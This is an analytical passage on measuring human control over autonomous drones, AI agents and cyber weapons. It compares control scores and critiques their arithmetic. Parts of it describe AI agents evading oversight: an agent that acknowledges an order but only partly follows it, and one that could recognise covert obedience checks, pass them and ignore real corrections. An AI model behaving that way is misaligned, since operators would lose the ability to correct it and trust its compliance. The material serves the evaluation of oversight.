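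Teams with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much control their operators have. Suppose two teams each avoid dangerous routes in 99 per cent of searches. Team A's software proposes a dangerous route in 10 per cent of searches, and its operator catches 90 per cent of these. Team B's software proposes one in 1 per cent of searches, and its operator catches none. If a busy day halves the share that operators catch, Team A's failure rate rises from 1 to 5.5 per cent, while Team B's stays at 1 per cent. Team B is safer that day, even though its operator never has any control over dangerous routes.

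Wojton and colleagues took their measures from earlier research and list more than 20 for the team alone, but they did not test the whole set or propose pass marks. The framework therefore works best for finding gaps in a test plan, such as when the plan has many measures of the machine but none of how the operator and machine share work.

### From requirements to service

Testing should begin with requirements, but these are often poor. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour can be inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It also says that the department's own measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet mature.

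The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from a European Union project on digital assistants in aviation, offers a starting point for evaluators without training in human factors. It recommends describing the users, the setting, how people and the system interact, the intended benefits and the practical constraints before choosing any measures. Evaluators should also set pass marks at this stage, because someone who sets them after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. Users can then review a prototype, for example through MITRE's heuristic evaluation, to find obvious gaps cheaply.

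The next stage is simulation with operators who have the same training and duties as the people who will use the system. SafeTeam recommends controlled experiments in which conditions differ in only one way, participants repeat the task enough times, and the order of conditions varies. For the search drones, half the operators might start with a new wind alert and half without it. This would show whether the alert helps, which a single demonstration could not.

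SafeTeam also sets out what makes a measure worth using. For workload, a good measure would:

- change when workload changes (sensitivity)
- stay the same when only something else changes (selectivity)
- distinguish between causes, such as time pressure and a confusing display (diagnosticity)
- work from underload to overload (range)
- work in different tasks (transferability)
- respond quickly enough to catch short peaks (temporal resolution)

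No single measure is likely to be enough, so SafeTeam recommends combining several. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that testing trust and teaming early, during development, helps avoid costly rework.

Once operators can handle normal runs, evaluators introduce disruptions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets binding procedures for operational testing, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it performs outside its expected range. They must also check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual calls for linking live systems to simulations so that testers can explore failures safely.

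The manual does not specify how often users must succeed, so each programme has to set its own threshold. It also excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until testing procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a planning tool built on a language model, although such a tool may be harder to predict than the systems it does cover.

A field trial can reveal what the simulator's designers left out, such as glare on a screen or a radio that drops out behind a hill. It can also test the simulator's accuracy. Suppose operators take a median of 35 seconds to redirect a drone in the simulator but 50 seconds in the field, under the same calm conditions. The simulator probably makes them look too fast in dangerous gusts as well, so meeting a 60-second deadline in simulated gusts should count for less. If the times match, the simulated results for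 conditions too dangerous to stage are more credible.

The last stage is monitoring the system in service, which can reveal slow changes. For example, operators may check routes less carefully after a quiet year, or a search team may move to an area with stronger winds. The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

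This work takes staff, but Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Although other offices run the operational tests, the shortage raises the question of who will read the monitoring data.

### A score that falls to the weakest component

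Some researchers want to combine the measurements into one number. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools. A computer would update the score throughout a mission:

CQS(t) = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the score.

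| Component | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| n₁: interpretation of orders | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
| n₂: effect of corrections | (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, up to 1 | 0.6 |
| n₃: agreement in beliefs | 1 − (largest gap between agent's and operator's confidence ÷ maximum gap), not below 0 | 0.6 |
| n₄: budget for irreversible actions | 1 − (amount used ÷ budget), not below 0 | 0.3 |
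| n₅: freshness of the operator's picture | 1 − (time since last confirmed update ÷ maximum time), not below 0 | 0.5 |
| n₆: coherence of the swarm | Share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The score then determines how much freedom the agents have:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operation |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | More frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only |
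| 0.2 to 0.4 | Self-preservation only, with human authorisation for each action |
| Below 0.2 | A preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. The corrections component is especially useful because it distinguishes acknowledging an order from following it.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the supposed target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander resets the drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86.

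The example is also calibrated inconsistently. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 gives a component score of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. Later, a ratio of 0.4 gives a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, at the edge of the next level of restriction, instead of 0.58.

The budget for irreversible actions causes another problem. Once an agent has used more than 40 per cent of it, the overall score falls below 0.6 and the rules freeze the rest, even if the operator has perfect control in every other respect. The alert for this component comes only after the agent has used more than 70 per cent, by which point it should already have lost nearly all its freedom.

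A minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose all six components are truly at 0.85, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. At least one reading will fall below 0.8 about 65 per cent of the time, so the system will usually appear to need extra checks when it does not. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration, that they could overload operators, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the agents less useful.

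### A weighted total for cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, use a weighted mean instead. Their score is for state-run software that selects its own targets and actions without human approval of each attack. Raters score five aspects of control from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the system (U), can predict it (P) and can override it (O), how much time people have to intervene (T), and whether they can audit its actions afterwards (A). The total is

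0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

Override has the largest weight, but a system that nobody can override still scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70 if it is perfect on every other measure.

Whether a total of 0.70 is enough depends on the target. The pass mark is 0.7π + 0.28, where π is the probability that the most civilian-like target really is civilian. The 0.28 comes from an assumed minimum ratio of 15 between military advantage and harm. The system fails when π is 0.85, because the pass mark is then 0.875, but it passes when π is 0.60 or less, even though nobody can stop it.

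Nayak and colleagues recognise that the total is not enough, because a system with an override score of only 0.60 and perfect scores otherwise totals 0.88 and clears the 0.875 mark. They therefore add a separate check, which requires override to reach about 0.93 and every other component to reach π, and both of these systems fail it.

With this check, the total no longer affects the verdict, because any system that meets all five minimums also clears the pass mark. The weights matter only for comparing systems. However, the treaty clause that Nayak and colleagues propose omits the check. It lets a state avoid responsibility for harm if the system's total exceeded the pass mark and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. A weapon that the state could not reliably stop could still exceed the pass mark.

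### The same data, three answers

The table combines the same five component scores using a weighted mean, a product and a minimum. The mean uses Nayak and colleagues' weights. The last row shows their hypothetical defensive system, with scores of 0.91, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95.

| System | Weighted mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, perfect otherwise | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 on everything | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
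| Override at 0.60, perfect otherwise | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 on everything | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Hypothetical defensive system | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The mean can give the same score to a system that nobody can stop and one that is fairly good at everything. The product avoids this, but it tends to fall as the number of components grows. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so splitting one component into two can lower the result without any change to the system. A product makes most sense when the scores are independent probabilities of steps that must all succeed.

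The minimum gives the same 0.60 to a system with one weakness as to a system with five. It is the safest of the three for deciding whether to pause a mission, but it provides little guidance on what to improve. Like Verhagen's control score, it treats equal marks on different components as equally serious.

A decision about whether to field a system is better based on a separate minimum for each property the task requires, in that property's own units. For the drones, evaluators might set minimums for the share of redirections completed before the deadline and the share of dangerous routes rejected. They can then use a weighted total to choose between systems that meet every minimum. They should still publish the separate results, because a total hides them, as does a single level on Dstl's maturity model.

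### Field, restrict or reject

A system that meets every minimum in all its intended conditions is a candidate for fielding. If a system fails only in conditions the evaluator can identify, restricting its use may be enough. One method listed in the Department of Defense guidebook, task-based certification, allows approval for some tasks and not others. For example, drones that fail only when their sole route home closes might receive approval for areas with two independent routes. If the failure could occur anywhere and no restriction would prevent it, the evaluator should reject the system until the designers fix it.

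A restriction works only if people can tell when it applies. The Melbourne swarm had a wind limit, but the pilot did not know how to check the wind speed at the altitude of the show. Evaluators should therefore test the restriction too, for example by checking whether operators refuse to launch when a second route is closed.

Setting a separate minimum for each measure makes a system less likely to pass by luck, but more likely to fail by bad luck. A good system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. Retesting is reasonable after a narrow failure, but not without limit, because a poor system with a 20 per cent chance of passing has a 49 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Evaluators should set the number of attempts in advance and count all the results, not just the best one.

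The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, the claim might be that one operator can bring four drones home when the valley closes, and the evidence might be the simulator times, the field comparison and the battery data. Unlike a single score such as 0.85, an assurance case lets a reader who doubts the simulator see which parts of the claim depend on it.

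### Whether the measures are valid

A set of measures is useful for a verdict only if good results predict human control in service. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Checking this is difficult because serious failures are rare. An evaluator would need about 2,300 missions with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing one whose operators intervene too late in 1 per cent of missions from one whose operators do so in 2 per cent. Systems with poor test results also tend not to enter service, so evaluators seldom learn whether those results were right.

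Many proposed scores have not reached the stage where this question arises. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, for example, proposes a benchmark for how people work with automation, but openly calls it hypothetical. The evidence behind other measures varies widely:

| Measure or score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, for situation awareness | 152 studies, which tested whether it detects expected differences |
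| MITRE's heuristic evaluation | A trial with users of one prototype |
| Verhagen's control score | 72 people supervising simulated robots |
| Wojton and colleagues' framework | Earlier research on individual measures, but no trial of the whole set |
| Sahoo's Control Quality Score | One invented mission |
| Nayak and colleagues' weighted score | Public records of 11 cyber operations, but no trial with operators |
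| Hora de Carvalho's benchmark | Hypothetical tasks |

Raters also have to agree. Nayak and colleagues had three instances of a language model score the same cases separately, and the intraclass correlation was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the scoring instructions are clear, but it is weak evidence that human experts would agree, because instances of one model probably tend to score alike. The researchers designed a panel of human experts but did not convene it.

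The models' scores also differed from the researchers'. The models scored the hypothetical defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, while the researchers scored it 0.91. The pass mark is 0.875, so the system passes only on the researchers' score. The result for the 11 past operations is more robust because they fail on both sets of scores. The researchers scored them between 0.19 and 0.66, and the models scored every one lower.

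A software update can also invalidate an earlier result. Suppose an update makes drones hover in strong gusts instead of turning back. The drones may perform better in automated tests, but operators who still expect them to turn back will predict their behaviour wrongly. The Department of Defense manual calls for as much test automation as possible, which makes it easy to recheck the machine after each update. Rechecking the operator still requires people, so evaluators need a short set of runs to repeat with operators whenever an update changes what the machine does or displays.

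Developers may also improve a score without improving control. In Nayak and colleagues' total, raising the audit score from 0 to 1 adds 0.10, as much as raising the override score from 0.60 to 0.93. Keeping complete logs for outside reviewers is probably much easier than building a reliable way to stop the weapon, so a developer short of the pass mark has a reason to improve the logs first.

The manual requires independent test data that developers never see, which guards against one form of this. Evaluators can likewise keep some disruptions secret. Sahoo's score uses a similar method during missions, where the system checks that the agent still obeys by sending it small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands. An agent that could recognise these checks might follow them and ignore real corrections, so evaluators should also compare its responses to the two.
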